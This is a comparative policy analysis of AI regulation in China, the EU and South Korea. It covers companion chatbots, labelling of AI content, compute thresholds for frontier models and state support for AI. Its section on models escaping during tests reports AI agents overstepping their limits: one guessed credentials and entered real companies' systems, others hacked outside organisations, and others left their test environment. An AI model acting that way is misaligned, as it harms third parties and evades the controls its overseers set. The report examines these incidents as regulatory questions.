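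Companies may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14 (Article 14). A virtual friend for a 15-year-old therefore seems legal without consent. But the app must have a minors' mode that lets parents see an overview of use, block characters and limit spending, and the company must take effective steps to identify minors.

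The company must give the widower guidance and clear warnings about risks (Article 15). The draft would have banned imitations of older users' relatives, including a chatbot that spoke like his late wife, but the final measures contain no such ban.

Users must provide details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they register. If a user is in severe distress, the chatbot must offer comfort and encourage the user to seek help. If there are clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or the user faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and call the guardian or emergency contact (Article 13). The draft would have required a human to take over conversations about suicide, but the final text lets the company decide how to help. To detect these situations, the company has to monitor intimate conversations, and an adult may not want a relative to learn about them.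 The article requires companies to protect privacy but doesn't specify how.

The company needs clear consent or a legal basis to share conversations with third parties, and users can copy or delete their chat history. Training a model on sensitive personal information from the chats generally requires separate consent (Article 16). The separate-consent rule would cover what the widower says about an illness, but probably not his views on football.

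The company must also file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment at launch. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the assessment has no separate heading for dependence, although dependence is the measures' main concern.

As evidence of the problem, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. This is worrying, but the answers are stated preferences and don't show that chatbots caused them.

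### What companies did

The largest companies responded by withdrawing customised characters. On 3 July, ByteDance's Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March, announced that it would shut its characters down on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen did the same, and Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Just Security reports that some Doubao and Qwen users had modelled characters on dead relatives and talked to them for years. The measures offer little to people already attached to a chatbot, because Article 20 only requires companies to announce a shutdown in advance and sets no minimum notice period.

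Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said in National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026) that compliance costs and uncertainty lead some companies to close a service rather than risk a violation, since they cannot tell how much emotion makes a conversation "emotional interaction". Zhang Linghan, who helped draft the scholars' 2024 AI law, told Southern Metropolis Daily in *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that there are no quantitative standards for when a chatbot is encouraging addiction or when a user's mood calls for human help.

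Developers of smaller apps were less cautious. In April and May, the newspaper's reporters found companion apps that let users skip minors' mode with one tap. After 15 July, one of those apps had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, and some of its characters were 16-year-old girls. Minors can also get around identity checks by registering with an adult's ID or phone number.

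The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the measures define vulnerable groups too crudely, and that users' mental condition should also count. This would help a depressed 30-year-old, whom the rules for minors and older people don't cover. But the company would have to collect even more intimate data to find out which users were depressed.

### China's labels

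China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. One of the cases behind them involved cloned recordings of Xiaomi founder Lei Jun complaining about traffic and swearing. The recordings drew over 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) requires two kinds of label. The chatbot's pictures need a conspicuous mark, and its voice needs a spoken or rhythmic signal or an on-screen notice. Each file must also carry hidden metadata that identifies it as AI-generated and gives the service's name or code and a reference number. A user may ask for a file without the visible label, but the company must then explain that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep the logs for at least six months.

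If the 15-year-old posts one of the pictures online, they must declare that it is AI-generated. The platform has to check as well, and its label depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata identifies the picture as AI-generated, the platform says so.
- If there is no such metadata but the user has declared it, the platform says that the picture may be AI-generated.
- If the platform only detects traces of AI, it labels the picture as suspected.

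The evidence on compliance is patchy. Poor labelling was one target of a CAC campaign that began in April 2026. In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to the regulator's notice on Phoenix's technology site (2026). But that figure covers several offences, so it doesn't show how much content lacks labels. Reporters checked a random selection of AI micro-dramas in September and found labels on most but not all of them, according to Sina Finance's *部分AI微短剧仍未标注AI* (2026).

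A university team's survey found that users' readiness to question content of unknown origin had risen by nearly 40% since the measures took effect, Procuratorial Daily reported. In one case, the team said, hidden labels helped cut the time needed to trace a fake news story to 12 hours, from an average of 72.

Labels cannot help people who overlook or misunderstand them. Workers' Daily's *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (2026) describes videos of a poor, tearful AI-generated boy called Xiaohai. Older viewers bought goods to support him, and some took trains to visit him.

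### The EU: notices, marks and manipulation

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the maker to design the app to tell users, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. One clear notice is therefore enough, however long someone uses the app.

The companion chatbot's voice, pictures and text must also carry machine-readable marks. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and The Paper's *欧盟AI标记过渡期结束* (2026) notes that the duty now covers every generative AI provider in the EU market. A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, combined several marking techniques because any one can fail, and proposed a common EU icon for deepfakes.

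The AI Act requires visible labels mainly for deepfakes, and deployers must add them. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) notes that this duty exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, who may account for much of what appears on social media. The AI Act would therefore not require the 15-year-old to label a deepfake before posting it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks. Labels are one way it suggests to do this, but they are not compulsory.

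Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive subjects. They also uploaded AI-generated content that carried standard provenance signals, and the platforms labelled 61% of it. The platforms often removed those signals after upload, so a maker can comply fully and still have its mark disappear. The audit took place before the December deadline, so later results may be better.

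The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability, which have applied since February 2025, are the AI Act's main protection against emotional harm. Suppose the chatbot pleads with the widower not to leave and then offers a subscription for longer conversations. This is illegal only if it seriously impairs his judgment, leads him to a decision he would not otherwise have made, and makes significant harm likely. Paying €10 for a subscription is unlikely to qualify as significant harm, but losing his savings might. The ban on exploiting vulnerability could protect both users because of their age, but it does not cover loneliness alone. Harm can build up over time, but someone would have to prove that the chatbot's design caused it.

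If the app infers the widower's mood from his voice, the maker will probably also have high-risk duties from December 2027, because the Act treats emotion recognition from biometric data as a risk. Inferring it from typed messages does not count. Chinese regulators require companies to look for signs of distress, but EU lawmakers are wary of doing so with biometric data such as voice.

### South Korea: notices and exceptions

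Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and to label its output. For sound, images or video that people could easily mistake for reality, the label must be clear enough for users to recognise. Artistic works may carry this label in a way that does not spoil them. The enforcement decree exempts cases where the use of AI is obvious, for example from the product's name, and where a company uses AI only for internal work.

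Under the ministry's guideline, a notice or logo on the screen is enough while a picture stays in the app. Once the user exports the picture, it needs either a visible mark or an invisible watermark together with a notice. An invisible mark is not enough for a deepfake. The duties apply to operators, so an ordinary user who posts the picture does not have to label it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has no rule on emotional dependence, and companion chatbots are not on its high-impact list. Privacy regulators in both Korea and the EU have done more about these products. Korea's regulator fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,000) in 2021 for training its companion chatbot, Lee Luda, on people's private messages without proper consent. Italy's regulator fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the company failed to check users' ages.

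### Fakes of real people

A user might ask the app for a nude picture of a classmate. The EU's new ban on AI for such images has applied since 2 December 2026, and by June 2027 member states must make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent in ways likely to cause serious harm. For several years Korea has punished people who make them, and since 2024 it has also been a crime there to possess or knowingly watch them.

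In China, victims can seek the fast court orders that the Supreme People's Court described in September. An official draft law on cyberbullying would also require platforms to trace, remove and report AI-generated abuse. AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reports that fines could reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan lists both online abuse and AI as preparatory projects, and the online abuse project already has a public draft.

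### Deception, dependence or disorder

| | China | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telling users it is AI** | Required, with further notices if they seem dependent | By the first interaction, unless obvious | In advance, unless obvious |
| **Marks on output** | Visible label and metadata | Machine-readable mark; visible label for deepfakes | Label, sometimes invisible; clear notice for deepfakes |
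| **Dependence** | Ban on encouraging it; two-hour reminders | Covered only by the bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | No rule in the AI Basic Act |
| **Minors** | No virtual partners or relatives; minors' mode | Ban on exploiting their age | No special rule for companions in the Act |
| **Suicidal users** | Intervene and call a contact | No specific duty in the AI Act | No specific duty in the Act |
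| **People who post AI content** | Must declare it | Exempt if purely personal | Not covered |

Korea's Act treats deception as the main harm, as does the EU's outside its bans. But people can still depend on a friend they know is artificial, as the grief over Doubao's characters shows. China's rules address this dependence much more directly. That is difficult to do because, as Just Security observes, the same conversation may be harmless comfort for one person and dependence for another. Reminders and easy exits let users judge which it is for them, while a ban on "excessively" humouring users leaves the decision to companies and officials.

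Chinese regulators also see a threat to social order. Even in private conversations, Article 8 bars companion chatbots from inciting subversion, contradicting core socialist values or promoting "historical nihilism", the official term for challenges to the Party's account of history.

Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 2,303 questions to 20 models in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. Foreign models also largely complied, and the main differences seemed to be on questions close to ideology. This suggests that much of what China requires is similar to what developers elsewhere already do, and that the political limits are the distinctive part.

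### Labels, identity and censorship

Critics of China's internet controls argue that labels and identity checks also make censorship easier. The metadata identifies the service and the file, though it does not have to name the user. Since the service may hold the user's real identity, officials could trace a satirical video as easily as a fraud. The cyberbullying draft would require platforms to verify people's identities before letting them post or use instant messaging.

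Officials say the purpose of the labels is to protect the public. The labelling measures cite people's lawful rights and the healthy development of AI. Zheng Fei, the law professor who commented on the traffic bill, told Procuratorial Daily that labels make it possible to establish who generated, altered and spread a piece of content. Chambers links the labels to the government's aim of a "clean and bright" internet, free of misinformation and deepfakes.

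A separate campaign on labelling short videos, which also covers staged scenes made without AI, shows how these aims can overlap. CCTV News reported in July that the CAC had punished accounts for unlabelled dramas. Some were deceptive, such as fake appeals for sick children. Officials said others stoked "social anxiety" with invented quarrels over bride prices, or misled the public with sad scenes of a single father delivering food with his child. It was reasonable to require labels on these scenes because they were fictional, but officials objected partly to the mood the scenes spread, which a label would not change.

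## The most capable models under the three systems

The most capable general-purpose models are harder to regulate by purpose than hiring software or companion chatbots, because one model can plan a holiday, find a security hole in a bank's software and explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The EU and South Korea therefore single out such models partly by training compute, and require their developers to look for severe risks. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025. South Korea's start at a compute threshold ten times higher, and it is unclear whether any model is subject to them yet. China deals with severe risks mainly through a framework that does not bind companies.

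### Counting the computation

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The training text contains 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb gives the training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes roughly four more operations.

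6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's line is 10^25 and South Korea's is 10^26, so this model is above the first and at less than a fifth of the second. To reach the Korean line with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens. (News reports often give the thresholds in "FLOPS", which is a speed. Both laws count total operations.)

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Securities Times reported that the NDRC's spokesperson praised Chinese developers in July 2026 for releasing open models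 on the trillion-parameter scale, but parameter count alone doesn't determine a model's compute.

The formula also leaves out later training, such as fine-tuning on particular tasks, which can add a good deal of compute. This training counts under the European Commission's guidelines, so a model slightly below the threshold after the first phase may cross it in the next.

### What the EU requires

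Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Commission lists risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, AI that escapes human control, threats to basic rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

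Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has exceeded or will exceed this threshold. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than others trained with similar compute, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on evidence such as test results or the number of business users.

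Unless the developer in the example won that argument, it would have to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It would also have to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (Article 55). Releasing the model openly would not exempt the developer from these duties.

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its duties. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,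 Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the code, it decides in advance how much help would be unacceptable. It then tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and adds safeguards. Before release, it reports its findings to the Commission's AI Office. If the risk is still unacceptable by its own standard, it may not go ahead. The developer therefore sets the most important limit itself, as the maker of the essay-marking program does when it decides what risk is "acceptable", although the AI Office can challenge the result.

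The code also specifies who inside the company must answer for these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the whole arrangement works. Companies must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team that must compete with product teams for it may not finish its tests before launch.

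Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but did not change these powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted while the amendment was still under negotiation.

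The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with a company's experts and reserves its formal powers for cases where those fail.

### Models that escape during tests

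In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it took to be part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules.

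These are small-scale examples of the loss-of-control and cyber risks that the code describes. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market". The Act also exempts AI that is still in development, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research before release.

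The Commission's reading is reasonable for models a company later sells in the EU, because a developer can hardly assess systemic risks properly if it starts on launch day, and the duty to notify can arise before training ends. It is harder to defend for models the company uses only in its own laboratory, even though these may be its most dangerous.

The available penalties are also poorly suited to accidents during testing. A recall achieves nothing if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut the model down and is using another. Pandit would rather have regulators specify the safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has fixed the problem.

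Regulators may not hear about an accident. The European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The reporting duty already applied, but the Commission could not fine companies until August.

### South Korea's three conditions

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires operators to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The duties apply only if the AI meets every one of these conditions in the enforcement decree:

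- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP,
- it is built and operated with the most advanced AI technology, and
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

The 1.8 × 10^25 model does not meet the first condition, so the Korean safety duties would not apply to it even if tests showed that it could help make a weapon. In the EU, its developer would already have notified the Commission. IAPP lists the higher threshold as one of the ways the ministry narrowed the law's scope.

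When the ministry published its draft decree in September 2025, no Korean or foreign model met the compute standard, according to Asia Business Daily, but the government expected some to do so soon. xAI's Grok 4 probably already met it, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had estimated that the model used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the ministry may have had no official figure. The largest models have improved greatly since then, and some very likely exceed the threshold now, but the ministry does not appear to have named any. It could also decide that a model above the threshold does not meet one of the vaguer conditions.

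*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called the safety duties a world first. South Korea may have been the first country to adopt such duties, but the EU's had already applied for almost six months when the officials made that claim.

The ministry issued guidelines on Article 32 the day the Act took effect, and in August 2026 it was consulting on a more detailed, binding notice. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) asks the ministry to wait, because a working group set up in March is expected to review the compute threshold. BSA is a software industry association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so it has an interest in delay. Still, companies would waste money preparing for rules that the ministry might replace within a year.

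BSA's best point is about companies that modify somebody else's model. The draft counts fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute, except for computation that did not "substantially contribute" to performance. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 1.5 × 10^25 to adapt it for hospitals. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, and if the change counts as "substantial", which the draft does not define, the second company takes on all the safety duties. These include assessing risks from the original training, which it may know almost nothing about. The original developer has none of these duties because its own model is below the threshold. In the EU, under the Commission's guidelines, the second company would not normally become the model's provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute.

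The draft also sets deadlines for reporting incidents:

| | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| **South Korea's draft notice** | Within 24 hours of learning of the incident | First response within 7 days of that report; causes, damage and prevention within 15 days |
| **EU code of practice** | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | Updates while the incident continues, then a final report |

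BSA considers 24 hours too short for reporting an incident and a fixed 15 days unrealistic for a full analysis. The second complaint is stronger, because a company can report within a day that its model has broken into somebody's network but may need months to explain why. BSA also worries that the draft's definition of an incident, which includes harm to any basic right, could cover an inaccurate answer. The ministry would then have to pick out reports of dangerous incidents from trivial ones.

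Testing expertise is supposed to come from the Korean AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2024 within ETRI, a state-funded research body. The Act, in the version listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), has a separate article on the institute. The institute is a research centre and cannot impose penalties. Its staff also follow the EU's work closely. For example, 최, 송 and colleagues translate and explain the EU code for Korean readers in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*.

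Limited funding may restrict what the institute and the ministry can do. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won (about $4 billion) on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, but less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on safety and trust. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that a lawmaker obtained these figures. A large gap is natural because data centres cost far more than test teams, but the safety budget is also small in absolute terms.

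The heads of several American AI companies had backed a slower pace of development that September. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected the idea and said that a country that is catching up cannot slow down as a leader can. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reports that Bae still wanted working "brakes" for the risks. The Act's safeguards are not fully enforced during its grace period.

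### What binds in China

China's most detailed official text on severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released it on 15 September 2025 to update the 2024 version. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a finer classification of risks, new principles for grading them, and measures covering an AI system's whole life cycle.

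The framework covers the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that escapes human control. It added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival (China Daily, 2025). These concerns are close to the EU's, and the regulator presumably doesn't object to them, since it hosts the commentary.

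The new version also deals at length with open models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that Chinese companies release many of them. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards, so any useful check has to come before release. The EU's power to recall a model is nearly useless for open models too.

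But the framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. The other Chinese texts differ in force:

| Text | What it covers | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision of AI | A law in force, but the duties fall on the state |
| Generative AI measures | Security assessment, mostly of content | Yes, for public services |
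| National standard on generative AI security | Training data, answers and refusals | Formally "recommended", but hard to avoid in the assessment |
| Framework 2.0 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and much else | No |
| 2026 plans and official statements | Comprehensive legislation and safety standards | No |

A Chinese company offering the 200-billion-parameter model to the public would therefore need official approval based largely on what the model writes. No general Chinese AI rule would require the company to test whether the model could hack a network without human help, though criminal and cybersecurity law would still apply to any damage. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, much faster than the EU code requires. The operator of the affected network has to make the report, not the developer of the model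 that broke in.

China's official statements on AI risk are stronger than its rules. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Party's Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks, and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260's updates while holding off on new binding rules. The CAC has since issued binding measures on companion chatbots, so it is willing to act when it sees a harm clearly, but it has not done so for weapons or loss of control.

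China's counterpart to the Korean institute, CnAISDA, links existing research organisations. According to a separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) study, it has promoted experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. These experts can advise the government and talk to foreign institutes, but cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

ITIF calls Korea's compute threshold a "blunt" obligation and wants oversight based on how systems perform. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Kimi K2, for example, was one of the strongest open models of its time, but its training used less than a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. They can also train a small model on a larger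 one's answers, or let a model reason for longer in use, which doesn't add to its training compute. A specialised biology model could be dangerous well below either threshold.

The 10^25 threshold also wrongly includes models that are far behind the best, and more of them pass it as computers get cheaper. Their developers then have to notify the Commission and either carry out the tests or argue that their models should be exempt.

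Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defend training compute as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is easy to calculate, and using it as a filter exempts almost every small company without anyone having to examine its products. Tests of dangerous abilities provide better evidence, but they are expensive, and a model may appear to lack an ability only because the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it. Heim and Koessler don't think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs.

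Their defence works fairly well for the EU, where a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model. It works badly for South Korea, where every regulated model must meet the threshold, so the ministry cannot apply Article 32 to a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs. The two further conditions don't solve this problem, because they can only exempt models above the threshold, such as large but harmless ones.

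Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party introduced a bill in August 2026 that could close this gap. According to 안, it would let the state designate models that seriously endanger national security or public safety. Lowering South Korea's threshold to the EU's level would cover more models but leave the basic problem in place. Designation also has a weakness, because officials must learn that a model is dangerous before they can act, and the developer usually knows first.

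### What the 2026 plans imply

Neither of China's 2026 legislative plans mentions severe risks, a compute threshold or a special category of advanced models. The State Council's plan lists computing power among the "common elements" of AI that need better legislation, but this probably concerns its supply more than its use as a measure of danger. The closest official commitment is the promise of life-cycle safety standards that Caixin reported in November. These standards could include tests for hacking or weapons knowledge, though the NDRC did not say so.

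The scholars' drafts contain more specific options, such as the 2024 draft's "critical AI" category for large foundation models and the Model Law's independent supervisory bodies. An official bill could include either idea, and the plans don't indicate which is more likely.

China seems unlikely to adopt a strict permit system for advanced models, because officials are proud of the country's open models and want them to spread. The Carnegie study of Framework 2.0 predicts that China will pursue safety through better evaluation "without the need for heavy-handed regulatory interventions". An AI law might therefore contain a short article on severe risks and leave the tests to TC260. That article could still matter a great deal if it made the tests compulsory before release.

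China could require developers to report dangerous incidents sooner than that. Regulators would not have to agree on a threshold for every model, and they already have a reporting system for cyberattacks. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law might give them enough legal basis to issue a departmental rule.

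## How each government promotes AI development

China, the EU and South Korea all say they want both AI development and safety. Their official texts therefore poorly support the common claim that China writes AI law for development and the EU writes it for safety. The three differ more clearly in how they use statutes to help companies. The EU's AI Act mainly eases duties that the Act itself imposes, while South Korea's Act requires the government to plan for AI development and allows it to fund that development. China already promotes AI on a large scale without an AI law.

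### The stated aims

Article 1 of the EU Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lists improving how the internal market works as the first aim. The Act is also meant to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and "supporting innovation". The market comes first partly because the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and lawmakers based the Act mainly on their power to harmonise market rules. The order is therefore weak evidence of how much they cared about each aim.

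The Korean Act's stated purpose is to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their lives and strengthen national competitiveness through the "sound development" of AI (*geonjeonhan baljeon*) and a foundation for trust. The EU Act's purpose clause doesn't mention national competitiveness. China has no purpose clause to compare yet, but its 2026 plans use a very similar phrase, "healthy development", which implies control as well as growth.

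Purpose clauses matter mostly when another provision is ambiguous. For example, a rejected job applicant in South Korea could cite the AI Basic Act's promise to protect people's rights when asking a court to overturn a narrow ministry reading of "high-impact". But a purpose clause would rarely defeat a clearly worded article, so the support measures are better evidence of what each law does for industry.

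### South Korea: duties to plan, permission to spend

| Support | What the government must do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | Adopt and carry out an AI plan every three years | – |
| Training data | Promote the production and sharing of data; run a system that gives private users access to it | Fund selected projects; produce data sets itself |
| Data centres | Pursue policies that encourage them | Give money and administrative help; help small firms and researchers use them |
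| Small firms | Consider them first in AI support schemes | Support start-ups with training and funding |
| Clusters | – | Designate areas where AI companies and laboratories gather, and support them |

Most of these duties are loose. Any government policy on data centres, however modest, would probably meet the Act's requirement. The duty to run a data system is firmer because anyone can check whether the system exists and what it contains.

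Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a small company that wants to train a model can look for data in the state's system. If the government runs a scheme for computing time, officials must consider small firms first, but a company can't demand that such a scheme exist. The Act doesn't set how much the government spends, so the ministry's spending plans for 2027 depend on the yearly budget.

The Act still helps the ministry by giving officials a legal basis for requesting money and by requiring a new government to produce a plan even if it has little interest in AI. Companies probably benefit most clearly from the data system and the more recent requirement that public bodies consider AI products first when buying.

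### The EU: help with the Act's own rules

Suppose the Toronto company wants to add mathematics to its essay-marking program and test it in a regulatory sandbox, under a regulator's supervision. It would apply to a national authority and agree with it on a plan covering the aims, methods and timetable. The authority would point out legal problems during the tests and then write a report that the company could use to help show that it complies.

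If the company followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it could not be fined under the AI Act for what it did in the sandbox. It would still have to compensate students for any harm, and taking part in the sandbox would not allow it to sell a system that breaks the rules.

Spain opened the EU's first AI sandbox in 2025. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, 2026) reports that the sandbox received 44 applications and took participants through three phases: training on the rules, adapting their systems and checking compliance. Eleven of the 12 systems that started had finished when it closed on 12 June 2026. The lessons went into public guides on the high-risk requirements. These guides may matter more than the sandbox because thousands of companies can read them.

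Other member states have been slow. In August 2025, 16 had not announced any plans, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note (Marcelin, 2026). In May 2026, only one of the 27 had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Denmark also runs one, but it concentrates on data protection, which may be why the count leaves it out. Spain's sandbox closed a few weeks later, with new calls planned. There seems to be no newer count, so it is unclear how many were open in early December.

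The Digital Omnibus gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to have a sandbox running. The postponed duties for Annex III systems begin only four months later. If the programme took as long as Spain's, a company that entered a sandbox on its first day would probably still be in it when the duties began.

The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. When the amendment was still a proposal, the law firm CMS gave 2028 as the sandbox's starting date. A central sandbox could reduce one risk Marcelin describes, that companies will choose the least strict national sandbox. It would need experienced staff, whom the national authorities are also trying to hire.

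**Testing outside a sandbox.** The Act's exemption for products in development does not cover tests in real conditions, but Article 60 lets providers of Annex III systems run such tests without joining a sandbox. The Toronto company would send a testing plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to object. The test could last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Students would normally have to give informed consent, and the company would have to be able to reverse or disregard the program's grades. This may suit a small company better than a sandbox because the company doesn't have to wait for a call for applications.

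**Smaller companies.** The EU generally counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Small mid-caps can have up to 749 employees and turnover of up to €150 million. Besides the simplified documents, smaller firms get priority in sandboxes, and small and medium-sized ones normally enter free. Fees for outside conformity assessments must take their size into account, but this wouldn't help the company that makes the essay marker, because it does its own assessment. Most of its costs would be for testing and staff time, and the Act does little to reduce either.

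The EU also promotes AI outside the Act. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, much of it private money. Comparing only the EU's AI statute with all of China's industrial policy therefore exaggerates the contrast between the EU and China.

### China: targets, funds and computing power

The State Council set out China's main programme for spreading AI in a 2025 policy document, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, usually called AI Plus. The document instructs ministries and local governments to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. Its target for new smart devices and AI agents is a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

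It isn't clear whether those percentages refer to people, companies or devices. Such targets, like Shenzhen's published lists of AI uses, can also become ends in themselves.

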